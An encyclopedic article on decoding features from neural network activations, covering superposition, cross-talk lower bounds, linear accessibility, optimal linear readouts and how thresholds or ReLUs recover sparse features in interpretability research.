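# Linear readout and other decoders of features in trained neural networks

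## What it means to read a feature from a network's activations

An artificial neural network passes its input, such as an image or text, through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a list of d numbers, the *activation vector* for that input. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, use this vector to try to tell which properties of the input, or *features*, the network represents, such as that a text is in French or mentions a dog. Some features are either present or absent, while others take a range of values. A *decoder*, or *readout*, is any rule that estimates features from the activation vector.

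In large language models, it seems rare for a feature to have one of the d numbers to itself, which makes features harder to read. Many single neurons (the units that produce the numbers) respond to several unrelated properties. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network holds more features than a layer has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the d-dimensional space and letting the directions overlap. Others had already proposed this explanation when *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small trained networks do it. Because the directions overlap, a measurement aimed at one feature also picks up a little of the others.

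To read features from an activation vector, a decoder can measure the vector along one direction per feature, do the same and then apply a threshold, or infer jointly which few features explain the whole vector. Researchers disagree about which of these describes trained networks. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) frames the disagreement as being over which "decoding interface" a trained network maintains.

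### Three features in two dimensions

Write F for the number of features, xᵢ for the value of feature i on a given input, and wᵢ for its direction. The activation vector is then

h = Σᵢ xᵢ wᵢ.

The *code* is the d × F matrix whose columns are the directions wᵢ. An input is *k-sparse* if at most k of the F features are active (nonzero) on it.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small code with F = 3 and d = 2. Each feature has an arrow of length one in the plane, and the arrows are 120° apart, so the inner product of any two is −½. Feature values are zero or positive. One way to read each feature is to take the inner product of h with that feature's arrow. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the three results are 1, −½ and −½, so features 2 and 3 have nonzero readings even though they are absent.

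That unwanted contribution is *cross-talk*. If a decoder reads feature i with some vector rᵢ, which may or may not equal wᵢ, the result splits into two parts:

rᵢ · h = (rᵢ · wᵢ) xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (rᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ.

The first part is the signal and the sum is the cross-talk. Sparsity matters a lot here because only active features contribute to the sum, and it has few terms when few features are active at once.

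### Linear representation and linear accessibility

The view that networks store features as directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, pulled two claims apart in it. *Linear representation* is a claim about how the activation vector is built: it equals the sum Σᵢ xᵢ wᵢ for some fixed set of directions. *Linear accessibility* is a claim about how the features can come back out. For every feature there must be a fixed vector rᵢ such that

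|rᵢ · h − xᵢ| < ε

for every input in some stated set, with ε the error one is willing to accept. In their main results the set contains all k-sparse inputs with values between −1 and 1.

In one illustration, the features "cat" and "happy" have directions that are not at right angles. A decoder can still read both perfectly, without cross-talk, by reading "cat" with a vector perpendicular to the "happy" direction and "happy" with a vector perpendicular to the "cat" direction. The vector used to read a feature can therefore differ from the vector used to write it.

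The same method works whenever the feature directions are linearly independent, which requires F to be no larger than d. It fails for the three arrows because a vector that reads feature 1 without cross-talk would have to be perpendicular to both w₂ and w₃, and in a plane only the zero vector is. Shrinking each reading vector to two thirds of its arrow gives readings of ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓ when feature 1 alone is active at value 1. Each reading is off by one third, and no choice of reading vectors gets every error below that. The code satisfies linear representation by construction, but it lacks linear accessibility for any tolerance under one third.

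Researchers long treated linear representation and linear accessibility as one claim. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "Linear representations make features 'linearly accessible'", which Garg and colleagues cite as an example. This was natural, because the two claims coincide without superposition. Even with superposition, cross-talk stays small when very few features are active, because a space of many dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. The difference between the claims grows with the number of active features. Garg and colleagues proved that a linear decoder that must succeed on every k-sparse input needs a width that grows nearly with the square of k, whereas other decoders can work with a width proportional to k, up to logarithmic factors.

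The choice of inputs matters as much as the code. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) scores a decoder by its average performance over a distribution of inputs instead of its worst case, using R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the feature's variance. By this measure a linear decoder can sometimes recover more features than there are dimensions, because real features occur together. If the feature values vary only within a d-dimensional subspace, a linear decoder can recover all F of them exactly. In the paper's networks, trained on which words appear together in Wikipedia text, cross-talk from "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas". This help would be missing when words appear in unusual combinations, such as "Christmas in July", an example given in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature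 superposition* (Vompa, 2026).

### Four families of decoder

Shi and colleagues sort decoders into four families, and the sections that follow use the same division:

- A *linear readout* estimates each feature by one inner product, possibly plus a constant.
- A linear readout followed by a nonlinearity applies the same simple function to each result separately. The function may be a cut-off that declares the feature present or absent (a *threshold readout*), or a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone.
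- *Sparse inference* searches, for each input afresh, for the sparsest set of features that explains the activation vector.
- An unrestricted decoder may be any function at all.

The three arrows show how these come apart. In the table, sparse inference knows that values cannot be negative.

| True values | Inner products with the arrows | After a ReLU | Sparse inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
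| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 1, 0.4, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the ReLU removes all the cross-talk. With two equally strong features, it identifies the right pair but halves their values. When one feature is much weaker than the other, the ReLU removes the weaker one entirely, while sparse inference gets both values right. In the last row, the three arrows cancel, so the activation vector is the same as for an input with no active features, and even an unrestricted decoder cannot distinguish the two inputs.

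The second row is a reason to distinguish two standards of success. *Value recovery* means estimating how strong a feature is, while *presence recovery* means only deciding whether it is active. The ReLU achieves presence recovery on that input but not value recovery, so a claim that a decoder "works" is ambiguous unless it specifies the standard.

The same distinction explains much of the confusion over the word "linear". A threshold readout is not a linear function of the activation vector, because its output jumps, but it uses one direction per feature, and the boundary between "present" and "absent" is a hyperplane. Vompa therefore treats linear decoding as a projection plus a threshold that separates active features from inactive ones, and counts decoders with a ReLU as linear in this sense. Garg and colleagues showed that if a bias and a ReLU, or any other increasing function, can separate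 the inputs that have a feature from those that lack it, then a plain inner product with a suitable threshold can too. Prieto and colleagues instead say that a feature is in "non-linear superposition" if only a ReLU decoder can recover it to the required R². The two usages are compatible, because Vompa applies "linear" to the decision boundary, while Prieto and colleagues apply it to the estimated value.

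A flat boundary still limits what a readout can detect. Suppose at most two features are active in the three-arrow code and their values are free to vary. The activation vectors of inputs that contain feature 2 then fill 240° of the plane, from the first arrow through the second to the third. A straight cut can mark off at most 180°, so no threshold readout can detect feature 2 on all of these inputs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a linear boundary in the space of features need not stay linear once the code compresses that space into fewer dimensions.

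### Why expect a network to read linearly?

The main argument for treating features as directions comes from Elhage and colleagues. A typical neuron takes the inner product of the activation vector with its weights, adds a constant and applies a nonlinearity such as a ReLU. If a feature has a direction, a neuron in the next layer can align its weights with that direction, and the feature will then consistently excite or inhibit it. This takes one step, whereas a feature stored in a more elaborate format would need several steps of decoding before the network could use it. Elhage and colleagues add that linear functions make up the vast majority of a network's computation, which makes directions the natural format for information in it.

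I think of this as, in effect, an argument about cost, and it carries weight for a single neuron.

If at most two features are active, two neurons in the next layer and a further layer that picks the larger output can recover x₂, even though no single direction can reliably detect feature 2. One neuron has weights perpendicular to w₁, the other has weights perpendicular to w₃, and both are scaled to give 1 on w₂. Their inner products with h are x₂ − x₃ and x₂ − x₁. When feature 2 is active, at least one of the other two features is zero, so the larger output equals x₂ exactly. When feature 2 is inactive, both neurons output zero.

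Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that several layers can build and read non-linear formats. They worked through an example that packs two numbers into one by rounding the first and storing the second in the gaps. They judged that such schemes are hard to learn and use too many neurons to be worth it, though they called this an intuition. Their objection concerns features that a network *stores* non-linearly, so it does not apply to the three arrows, which are stored linearly and only read non-linearly. Garg and colleagues leave decoders with two or more layers as an open problem. Vompa points to a proof that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can carry out an iterative form of sparse inference, but the proof does not show whether they learn to do so in training.

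The example also shows why one has to name the *reading point*, the place in the network where a decoder takes its input. Before the ReLU, no flat boundary separates inputs with feature 2 from inputs without it. After the ReLU, the sum of the two neurons' outputs, which is a linear readout, is positive exactly when feature 2 is active. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that claims about linearity are well defined only relative to a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. They cite a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white reached 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99% in the fourth layer.

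### What depends on the answer

Three common tools each assume some form of linearity, but the form differs. A *linear probe* is a linear readout, often with a threshold, that a researcher trains on labelled activation vectors. It relies on linear accessibility. *Steering* adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation vector to change what the network does. For example, when researchers at Anthropic strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, its output shifted towards the topic of the bridge. Steering relies mainly on linear representation. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that reconstructs each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. It relies on linear representation for this sum, and on linear accessibility because its standard encoder reads each feature with one inner product and a cut-off.

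If a network's features could be recovered only by sparse inference, some of these tools would fail more than others. Steering might still work, but a probe could score badly on a feature that the activation vector fully encodes. Shi and colleagues warn against treating a low linear-probe score as proof that a feature is absent. A sparse autoencoder could have learned every feature's direction correctly and still identify the wrong features as active.

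People often conflate three questions about reading a feature from a network's activations: whether a decoder exists, whether an analyst can find it, and whether the network uses it.

Whether a decoder exists is a mathematical question once the code and the inputs are known. The table above settles it for the three arrows, and the theorems of Garg and colleagues do so for much larger codes.

Finding the decoder is harder, because an analyst of a trained network usually does not know the code and has to estimate it from samples of activation vectors. Good reconstruction is weak evidence that the estimate is right. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. It is also not always clear which step has failed. Vompa suggests that the linear encoder of sparse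 autoencoders could explain why they fail on new combinations of familiar features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues, who documented those failures, attribute them mainly to difficulty in learning the directions rather than to the inference that follows.

A decoder's accuracy alone cannot show whether the network uses a feature, because that is a causal question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a language model's final layer recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance, on trials where the model itself answered wrongly.

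To test whether a network uses the information that a probe has found, researchers can remove that information and measure how the network's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes this method, called amnesic probing. A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the change in behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a similar result in the model Qwen3 14B. Linear maps often recovered a word's category with reasonable accuracy, but the directions they identified only weakly controlled the model's predictions.

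A weak effect of this kind has several possible explanations. The network may not use the feature, or it may read the feature with a different decoder from the analyst's. The analyst may also have pushed along the vector used to read the feature when the vector used to write it points in a different direction.

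## Reading along a direction: cross-talk and its lower bound

A linear readout estimates feature i as rᵢ · h, which is a signal plus cross-talk from other active features. To find how small the cross-talk can be for all features at once, we can collect the coefficients in one matrix. Let W be the code, with the writing directions wᵢ as its columns, and let R be the F × d matrix whose rows are the reading vectors rᵢ. In the F × F product M = RW, the entry Mᵢⱼ = rᵢ · wⱼ is the amount that one unit of feature j adds to the reading of feature i, and the diagonal entry Mᵢᵢ is the *gain* of feature i. A perfect readout would make M the identity matrix, with gains of one and no cross-talk.

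If there are more features than dimensions (F > d), M cannot equal the identity matrix. The readings are computed from only d numbers, so M has rank at most d, while the identity matrix has rank F.

### A floor under mean-square cross-talk

The same observation gives a minimum distance between M and the identity. Suppose every gain is one. The trace of M, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, is then F. The rest of the argument uses the singular values of M, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes. They add up to at least the trace, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries. A matrix of rank at most d has at most d nonzero singular values, and if d numbers add up to at least F, their squares add up to at least F²/d. Hence

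Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ² ≥ F²/d.

The diagonal accounts for F of this total. Subtracting it and dividing by the F(F − 1) off-diagonal entries gives

mean-square cross-talk ≥ (F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

Communications engineers know a version of this result as the Welch bound. *Frame Moments and Welch Bound with Erasures* (Haikin and Zamir, 2018) describes it as a lower bound on the root-mean-square correlation among unit vectors, with applications such as spread-spectrum radio. That version compares the directions with one another, which is the same as reading each feature with the vector that writes it. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* proves the form above, in which the reading vectors can be chosen independently of the writing vectors.

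For d = 50 and F = 100, the floor is 50/(50 × 99) = 1/99, or about 0.0101. Its square root is about 0.1, so a typical unwanted coefficient is at least a tenth of the signal. If k other features are active with values of +1 or −1 and random signs, their contributions partly cancel and the cross-talk is typically about 0.1√k, which is 0.2 for four features and 0.5 for twenty-five. If all the contributions have the same sign, they add up to 0.1k, so five features reach 0.5.

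Storing more features raises the lower bound on cross-talk only a little. With d fixed at 50, the bound rises from 0.0101 at a hundred features to just under 0.02 at a million, and it never exceeds 1/d. The number of features active at once affects a linear readout far more than the number stored.

### Why the gains must be one

The lower bound is meaningful only with the condition on the gains, because without it, shrinking the reading vectors would shrink the cross-talk. For the three arrows at 120° from the previous section, F = 3 and d = 2, so the bound is ¼. Reading each feature with its own arrow meets this bound exactly, since every off-diagonal entry is −½, which squares to ¼.

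*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* now reads feature 1 with a tenth of its arrow and the other two features with a twentieth of theirs. The largest off-diagonal entry drops to 1/20 in size, a tenth of the supposed minimum of ½. But the gains also drop, to 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20, and dividing each reading by its gain brings the largest cross-talk back to ½. The loophole also causes trouble in practice, because a numerical optimiser with no constraint on the gains lowered the cross-talk in this way.

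The bound therefore limits the ratio of cross-talk to gain. This ratio is also the natural quantity for presence recovery, because rescaling a reading vector only rescales its cut-off.

For value recovery the scale does matter, and the best gain for average squared error is usually below one. Shi and colleagues work this out for uncorrelated features that all have variance σ², where no linear readout can bring the total squared error below σ²(F − d). If the features' directions are unit vectors that form a tight frame, meaning they cover all d dimensions evenly, reading each feature along its own direction gives an error of σ²F(F − d)/d, which is F/d times the minimum. With d = 50 and F = 100, the error is 100σ² and the minimum is 50σ².

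The better readout uses the same directions as the worse one but halves every reading. This halves each signal and reduces the squared cross-talk to a quarter. Shrinking the three arrows to two thirds in the previous section involved the same tradeoff.

The floor also explains why no linear readout of the three arrows could get every error below one third. Suppose every reading is within δ of the truth whenever a single feature is active at value 1. Each gain is then at least 1 − δ and each cross-talk coefficient is at most δ in size, so δ/(1 − δ) is at least the square root of the floor. For the arrows, that root is ½, so δ ≥ ⅓. For d = 50 and F = 100, δ ≥ 0.091, so some reading is off by at least 9% of a feature's full value even when only one feature is active.

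### The best linear readout of a given code

The floor applies to every code, but a particular code may be unable to reach it. To find the least cross-talk that a given W allows, take one feature at a time and choose the vector r that minimises

Σⱼ≠ᵢ (r · wⱼ)², subject to r · wᵢ = 1.

Let S = WWᵀ, a d × d matrix that records how heavily the writing directions load each part of the space, and assume that those directions span all d dimensions. The sum over every j, including i itself, is rᵀSr, so the quantity to minimise is rᵀSr − 1. The minimum lies at

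rᵢ = S⁻¹wᵢ / ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀ S⁻¹ wᵢ,

and the total squared cross-talk that remains is 1/ℓᵢ − 1.

ℓᵢ is the *leverage* of feature i, usually written hᵢ, but here h is the activation vector. The vectors S⁻¹wᵢ are the rows of the pseudoinverse of W. The pseudoinverse reads feature i with gain ℓᵢ, and dividing by ℓᵢ sets that gain to one. For any given code, the gain-calibrated pseudoinverse is therefore the linear readout with the least mean-square cross-talk. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* traces this optimisation to the Capon beamformer of 1969, a rule for combining sensors that keeps unit gain for one signal and minimises the power of everything else.

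Suppose a code in the plane has directions w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (1, 1)/√2, with w₃ halfway between the other two. Reading feature 1 along w₁ gives cross-talk of 0 from feature 2 and 0.71 from feature 3, for a total squared cross-talk of ½. The formula instead gives r₁ = (1, −⅓), which is tilted away from w₃. This introduces cross-talk of −0.33 from feature 2 but reduces the cross-talk from feature 3 to 0.47, so the total squared cross-talk falls to ⅓.

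The leverages in this example are ¾, ¾ and ½, which add up to 2. Leverages always add up to d, because their sum is the trace of S⁻¹WWᵀ, the d × d identity matrix. Each leverage lies between 0 and 1, and we can think of it as the share of a dimension that the feature has to itself. A feature with leverage 1 has a whole dimension, so a linear readout can recover it with no cross-talk. For a feature with leverage ½, the total squared cross-talk is at least 1.

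Averaging over features shows when a code reaches the floor. The least mean-square cross-talk of the code is

(Σᵢ 1/ℓᵢ − F) / (F(F − 1)).

Since the leverages have a fixed sum, the sum of their reciprocals is smallest when they are all equal to d/F. In that case the expression equals (F − d)/(d(F − 1)). A code therefore meets the bound exactly when its leverage is equal across features, and unequal leverage always puts it above. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* gives the excess in closed form. With c = d/F for the mean leverage,

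Σᵢ 1/ℓᵢ − F²/d = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − c)² / (c²ℓᵢ).

Each term has ℓᵢ in the denominator, so a few features with very low leverage can account for most of the excess. The table compares three possible codes with d = 50 and F = 100, each read by its calibrated pseudoinverse.

| Code | Leverage | Total squared cross-talk on each feature | Mean-square cross-talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features spread evenly | ½ for all | 1 | 0.0101 |
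| 25 features with a dimension each, 75 spread evenly over the other 25 | 1 for 25, ⅓ for 75 | 0 for 25, 2 for 75 | 0.0152 |
| 50 perpendicular directions, each used for two features | ½ for all | 1 | 0.0101 |

The code in the last row meets the floor exactly, yet no decoder can tell apart two features that share a direction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* constructs this kind of code by stacking copies of one set of perpendicular directions. All of a feature's cross-talk comes from the one other feature that shares its direction, with a coefficient of 1, and none from the other 98. An average over pairs cannot distinguish this from a code in which 99 features each contribute about a tenth. Random codes also come very close to the floor, so a trained network's closeness to it is not in itself evidence about its training.

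The average also gives every pair of features equal weight, whereas the error in use depends on which features occur together. For any readout with gains of one, the input distribution affects the expected squared error only through the average products xᵢxⱼ. If two features never appear on the same input, large cross-talk between them can still give a false reading of the absent one, but it cannot distort the reading of the one that is present. When features are correlated, such as "December" and "Christmas", the readout that minimises the actual error will generally differ from the calibrated pseudoinverse.

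### How many dimensions every sparse input needs

Readout can fail badly on particular inputs even when the average is low. Garg and colleagues asked how large d must be for features to be linearly accessible within ε on every k-sparse input with values between −1 and 1, if a designer can choose both W and R.

Their upper bound is

d = O(k² log F / ε²),

and the proof is a simple random construction. Fill W with entries of +1/√d and −1/√d chosen by coin flips, and read each feature along its own direction. Every gain is exactly one. The inner product of two different columns is the average of d random signs, and by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, it exceeds μ in size with probability at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than F²/2 pairs of columns. Once d reaches about 4 ln F / μ², there is a positive chance that all of them stay below μ, so a code with that property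 exists. At most k features are active, so the cross-talk on any reading is then less than kμ, and setting μ = ε/k gives the result.

For a million features, ten of them active, and a tolerance of ½, this proof requires about 22,000 dimensions. Squaring the number of features to a trillion only doubles that, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of features, which is why a layer can hold exponentially many. Doubling the number of active features to twenty quadruples the requirement. It grows with the square of that number because the proof covers the worst combination, where all the overlaps have the same sign. Random directions overlap by about 1/√d, so k overlaps of the same sign add up to k/√d, which stays below ε only when d exceeds k²/ε².

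Perhaps a cleverer code could avoid the square. Garg and colleagues showed that none can avoid much of it:

d = Ω((k² / log k) · log(F/k)) for fixed ε.

The Welch bound alone would not prove this, because it only shows that some writing directions must overlap, and the reading vectors can differ from the writing directions, as the plane example showed. The proof therefore has to cover the matrix M = RW for arbitrary R, and it is by contradiction.

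Two features *interfere* if either contributes more than ε/k in absolute value to the reading of the other. If 2k other features each contributed that much to the reading of some feature i, at least k of the contributions would have the same sign. On an input where those k features have value 1 and feature i is absent, their cross-talk would add up to more than ε in absolute value, which breaks the guarantee. So it is enough to show that if d is too small, some feature's reading must receive contributions this large from 2k other features.

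This uses a theorem from Alon's *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*. If an n × n matrix has ones on its diagonal and no other entry larger than η in size, its rank is at least a constant times log n / (η² log(1/η)), provided that η lies between 1/√n and ½. The proof starts from the same trace-and-rank argument as the cross-talk floor, which on its own can never force a rank above 1/η², however many features there are. Alon gets the factor of log n by raising every entry of the matrix to the p-th power. This leaves the ones on the diagonal unchanged and shrinks the other entries to at most ηᵖ in size. If the original matrix has rank d, the new one has rank at most about the number of ways of choosing p items from d + p. With p chosen so that ηᵖ is about 1/√n, the trace-and-rank argument forces the new matrix to have a rank of at least about n/2, which is possible only if d is large.

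Applying the theorem to all of M with η = ε/k yields only one interfering pair, so Garg and colleagues apply it to every subset of F/(4k + 1) features. They first rescale the rows, because the gains may be as low as 1 − ε. If d is too small, every subset of that size contains an interfering pair. In a graph with a point for each feature and a line between each interfering pair, every set of F/(4k + 1) points therefore contains a line. Turán's theorem gives a minimum number of lines for such a graph, and this minimum is large enough that some row of M must have at least 2k large entries, which is the contradiction.

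The lower bound requires ε > √5 · k^(3/2) / √F, so that η stays in the range that Alon's theorem allows. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable because F dimensions always suffice, so no lower bound can exceed F. The tolerance must also be small enough to rule out a readout that always outputs zero, which is never off by more than 1. Shi and colleagues state the result for fixed ε below ½, with k at least 2 and growing no faster than log F, and for sufficiently large F.

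For a million features and k = 10, ε only has to exceed 0.07. With a hundred features, it has to exceed 0.63 even at k = 2, which rules out every tolerance below ½. The theorem therefore does not cover a network with d = 50 and F = 100, and results about networks of that size need other arguments.

### Writing directions and reading directions

A linear readout requires each reading vector rᵢ to have an inner product close to one with its own feature's writing direction wᵢ, and to be nearly perpendicular to the writing directions wⱼ of the *other* features. This does not directly constrain the angle between two writing directions or between two reading vectors, so the writing directions need not be perpendicular, as the "cat" and "happy" example showed.

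A construction by Garg and colleagues, slightly simplified here, starts from a code with nearly perpendicular unit directions c₁, …, c_F and adds two spare dimensions, with unit vectors a and b. It writes feature i along wᵢ = cᵢ + 10a and reads it with rᵢ = cᵢ + 10b. Any two writing directions are then almost parallel, with a cosine of about 0.99, and so are any two reading vectors. A feature's own writing and reading directions have a cosine of only about 0.01. Yet the added terms contribute nothing to the inner product of rᵢ and wⱼ, which is exactly cᵢ · cⱼ, so the readout works as well as it did in the original code.

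The construction relies on long vectors. Garg and colleagues also prove that if no writing or reading vector is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's two directions is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With unit vectors and a small ε, each feature has nearly the same direction for writing and reading, and different features are nearly perpendicular, as in the familiar picture.

Long reading vectors also amplify noise in the activations in proportion to their length. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) makes a related argument about networks that only approximate the best linear decoder. If a network's reading vector is off by a small vector e, the reading is off by e · h. The paper expects the largest errors when the active features have similar writing directions, because h is longest then.

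The difference between the two kinds of direction matters in practice because a linear probe finds only the reading direction, whereas steering needs the writing direction. A sparse autoencoder has separate weights for reading features (its encoder) and for writing them (its decoder). Researchers have been unsure which weights give a feature's "true" direction, but according to Garg and colleagues, a feature has both a reading and a writing direction.

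A standard way to recover a feature's writing direction from its reading vector is to multiply the vector by the covariance matrix of the activations. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* interprets classifiers trained on brain scans this way, multiplying each classifier's weights by the covariance matrix of its inputs. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the covariance matrix of the activations is proportional to S. The best reading vector is S⁻¹wᵢ up to scale, so the product points along wᵢ. In the lopsided plane example, multiplying r₁ = (1, −⅓) by S gives (4/3, 0), which points along w₁. If the features are correlated, the recovery is no longer exact, because the product also includes the writing directions of features that tend to occur with feature i.

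Steering with probes can fail for reasons other than confusing the reading and writing directions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction to raise a language model's success rate, including a probe's weights and the difference between the average activations for successful and unsuccessful answers. None consistently changed success on held-out questions. For a feature that is present or absent independently of the others, a difference of averages estimates the writing direction, so its failure suggests that there was another problem too, such as the probe having picked up something merely correlated with success. The evaluations were small, and one used only 12 held-out tasks.

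### Worst cases and typical inputs

The k² in the dimension count comes from requiring one code and one readout to work on every sparse input, even when all the cross-talk has the same sign. A million features can form more than 10⁵³ sets of ten, and few of them will occur in a network's inputs.

Vompa calculates what happens without this demand. Fix any one set of k active features, draw the writing directions at random, and read each feature along its own direction. In the absence of noise, every reading is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ once

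d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2F/δ).

The required dimension now grows linearly with the number of active features, because contributions with random signs add up to about √k/√d instead of k/√d. For a million features, ten active, a tolerance of ½ and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives about 1,500 dimensions, compared with 22,000 for the worst-case construction. In simulations with 512 to 4,096 features, Vompa found that a Gaussian approximation to the cross-talk closely predicted the failure rate when failures were rare.

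This is a better guide to typical performance, but it assumes that the directions are random and independent of which features are active. Training can instead give related features related directions, as it did with "December" and "Christmas", which can help or hurt depending on the inputs. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative partly for this reason.

Neither count is a limit for all decoders. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues also applies to using a cut-off or a ReLU to recover which features are present, but not to sparse inference, for which on the order of k log(F/k) dimensions are enough.

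## Reading with a threshold or a ReLU

On a sparse input, almost every feature is absent, so most of the cross-talk in a linear readout falls on features whose true value is zero. A threshold or a ReLU can remove this cross-talk by setting small or negative readings to zero. How much this helps depends on how often features occur together and on whether the decoder must be right on every sparse input or only on most.

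### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example, from Shi and colleagues, has F = 2 and d = 1. Each feature has value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The code writes them in opposite directions along a line, so

h = x₁ − x₂.

The ReLU decoder estimates x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). The best linear decoder estimates them as p + h/2 and p − h/2.

| True values | Probability | h | ReLU decoder | Best linear decoder |
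|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | p, p |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | p + ½, p − ½ |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | p − ½, p + ½ |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | p, p |

The ReLU decoder fails only in the last row, where the two features cancel and it reports both as absent. Its mean squared error on each feature is therefore p². The variance of a feature is p(1 − p), which gives

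R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.889 for p = 0.1 and 0.990 for p = 0.01. The linear decoder has an R² of exactly ½ at every p, because each feature accounts for half the variance of h.

Sparsity does not help the linear decoder, which makes an error of about ½ on both features whenever either one fires alone. As p falls, these errors become rarer, but only in proportion to the occasions when there is anything to detect. The ReLU decoder makes errors only when both features fire, so its errors become rare much faster.

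No decoder can do much better than the ReLU, because no decoder can distinguish the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), which both give h = 0. When h = 0, the best decoder outputs the conditional probability that both features are active, which is about 1.2% at p = 0.1. This raises R² from 0.889 to 0.890.

We can also ask whether sharing the dimension was worthwhile. The alternative is to give the whole dimension to x₁ and always guess p for x₂, for a total squared error of p(1 − p). A linear decoder of the shared code has exactly the same total error, so for a linear decoder sharing gains nothing. The ReLU decoder's total is 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below ⅓. At p = 0.01 it is about fifty times smaller. (Shi and colleagues compare against a cruder alternative that guesses zero for the dropped feature, and sharing then wins for any p below ½.)

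### Three and five features in a plane

The three arrows at 120° from the first section work in a similar way. When one feature is active, the ReLU recovers it exactly at any strength, because all the cross-talk is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The feature's own value cannot be negative, so it passes through unchanged.

The cancellation that makes three equally active features look like none also affects other inputs. Adding the same amount to all three values leaves h unchanged, so (1.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (1, 0, 0) produce the same activation vector. No decoder can distinguish them without information about which input is more likely.

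A ReLU by itself can support at most twice as many features as dimensions in this way, because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can have inner products with one another that are all zero or negative. In a plane, the limit is four. With five directions in a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.31, which a ReLU does not remove because it is positive.

The remedy is to add a negative constant, called a *bias*, before the ReLU. If the five arrows are lengthened until each feature's gain is 1.45, and the bias is −0.45, a single feature active at value 1 reads 1. Its two neighbours read 0, and the ReLU sets the negative readings of the other two to 0. This is exact for a feature that is either 0 or 1, but a feature at half strength reads about 0.28, and one below 0.31 reads 0. The bias therefore makes presence recovery work for strong features but makes value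 recovery worse.

### What a ReLU autoencoder learns

Small networks find arrangements like these in training. Elhage and colleagues used an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here x is the list of F feature values, x̂ is the reconstruction, and b holds one bias per feature. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over many random sparse inputs. Elhage and colleagues also weighted each feature's error by an assigned importance. W appears twice, so the network must read each feature along the same direction it uses to write that feature.

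In one experiment they gave the network five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, which is two copies of the one-dimensional code above. At 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU kept only the most important features, however sparse the inputs were.

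The one-dimensional example explains the trend. Dropping a feature causes an error every time it fires, so the expected error is proportional to p. Storing it in an overlapping direction causes two kinds of error. The first is cross-talk onto absent features, which also occurs at a rate proportional to p, but the ReLU and the bias can remove most of it. The second is interference between features that fire together, which remains but occurs at a rate proportional to p². When p is small enough, storing the extra feature causes less error than dropping it. However, the decoder also shrinks the values of active features, as Shi and colleagues note.

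### Linear and non-linear superposition

The argument so far assumes that features fire independently. Words in a text do not, and Prieto and colleagues studied what the same kind of autoencoder does when features are correlated. They start from three definitions, each relative to a tolerance ε:

- A set of features is in *superposition* if the direction of each has a nonzero inner product with that of at least one other in the set, and one decoder recovers every feature in the set with R² ≥ 1 − ε.
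- A feature in such a set is in *linear superposition* if some linear decoder also reaches R² ≥ 1 − ε on it.
- It is in *non-linear superposition* if some decoder reaches that R² but no linear decoder does.

By these definitions, the two features in one dimension are in non-linear superposition for any ε below ½ if p is at most ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.1, p can be at most 1/11.

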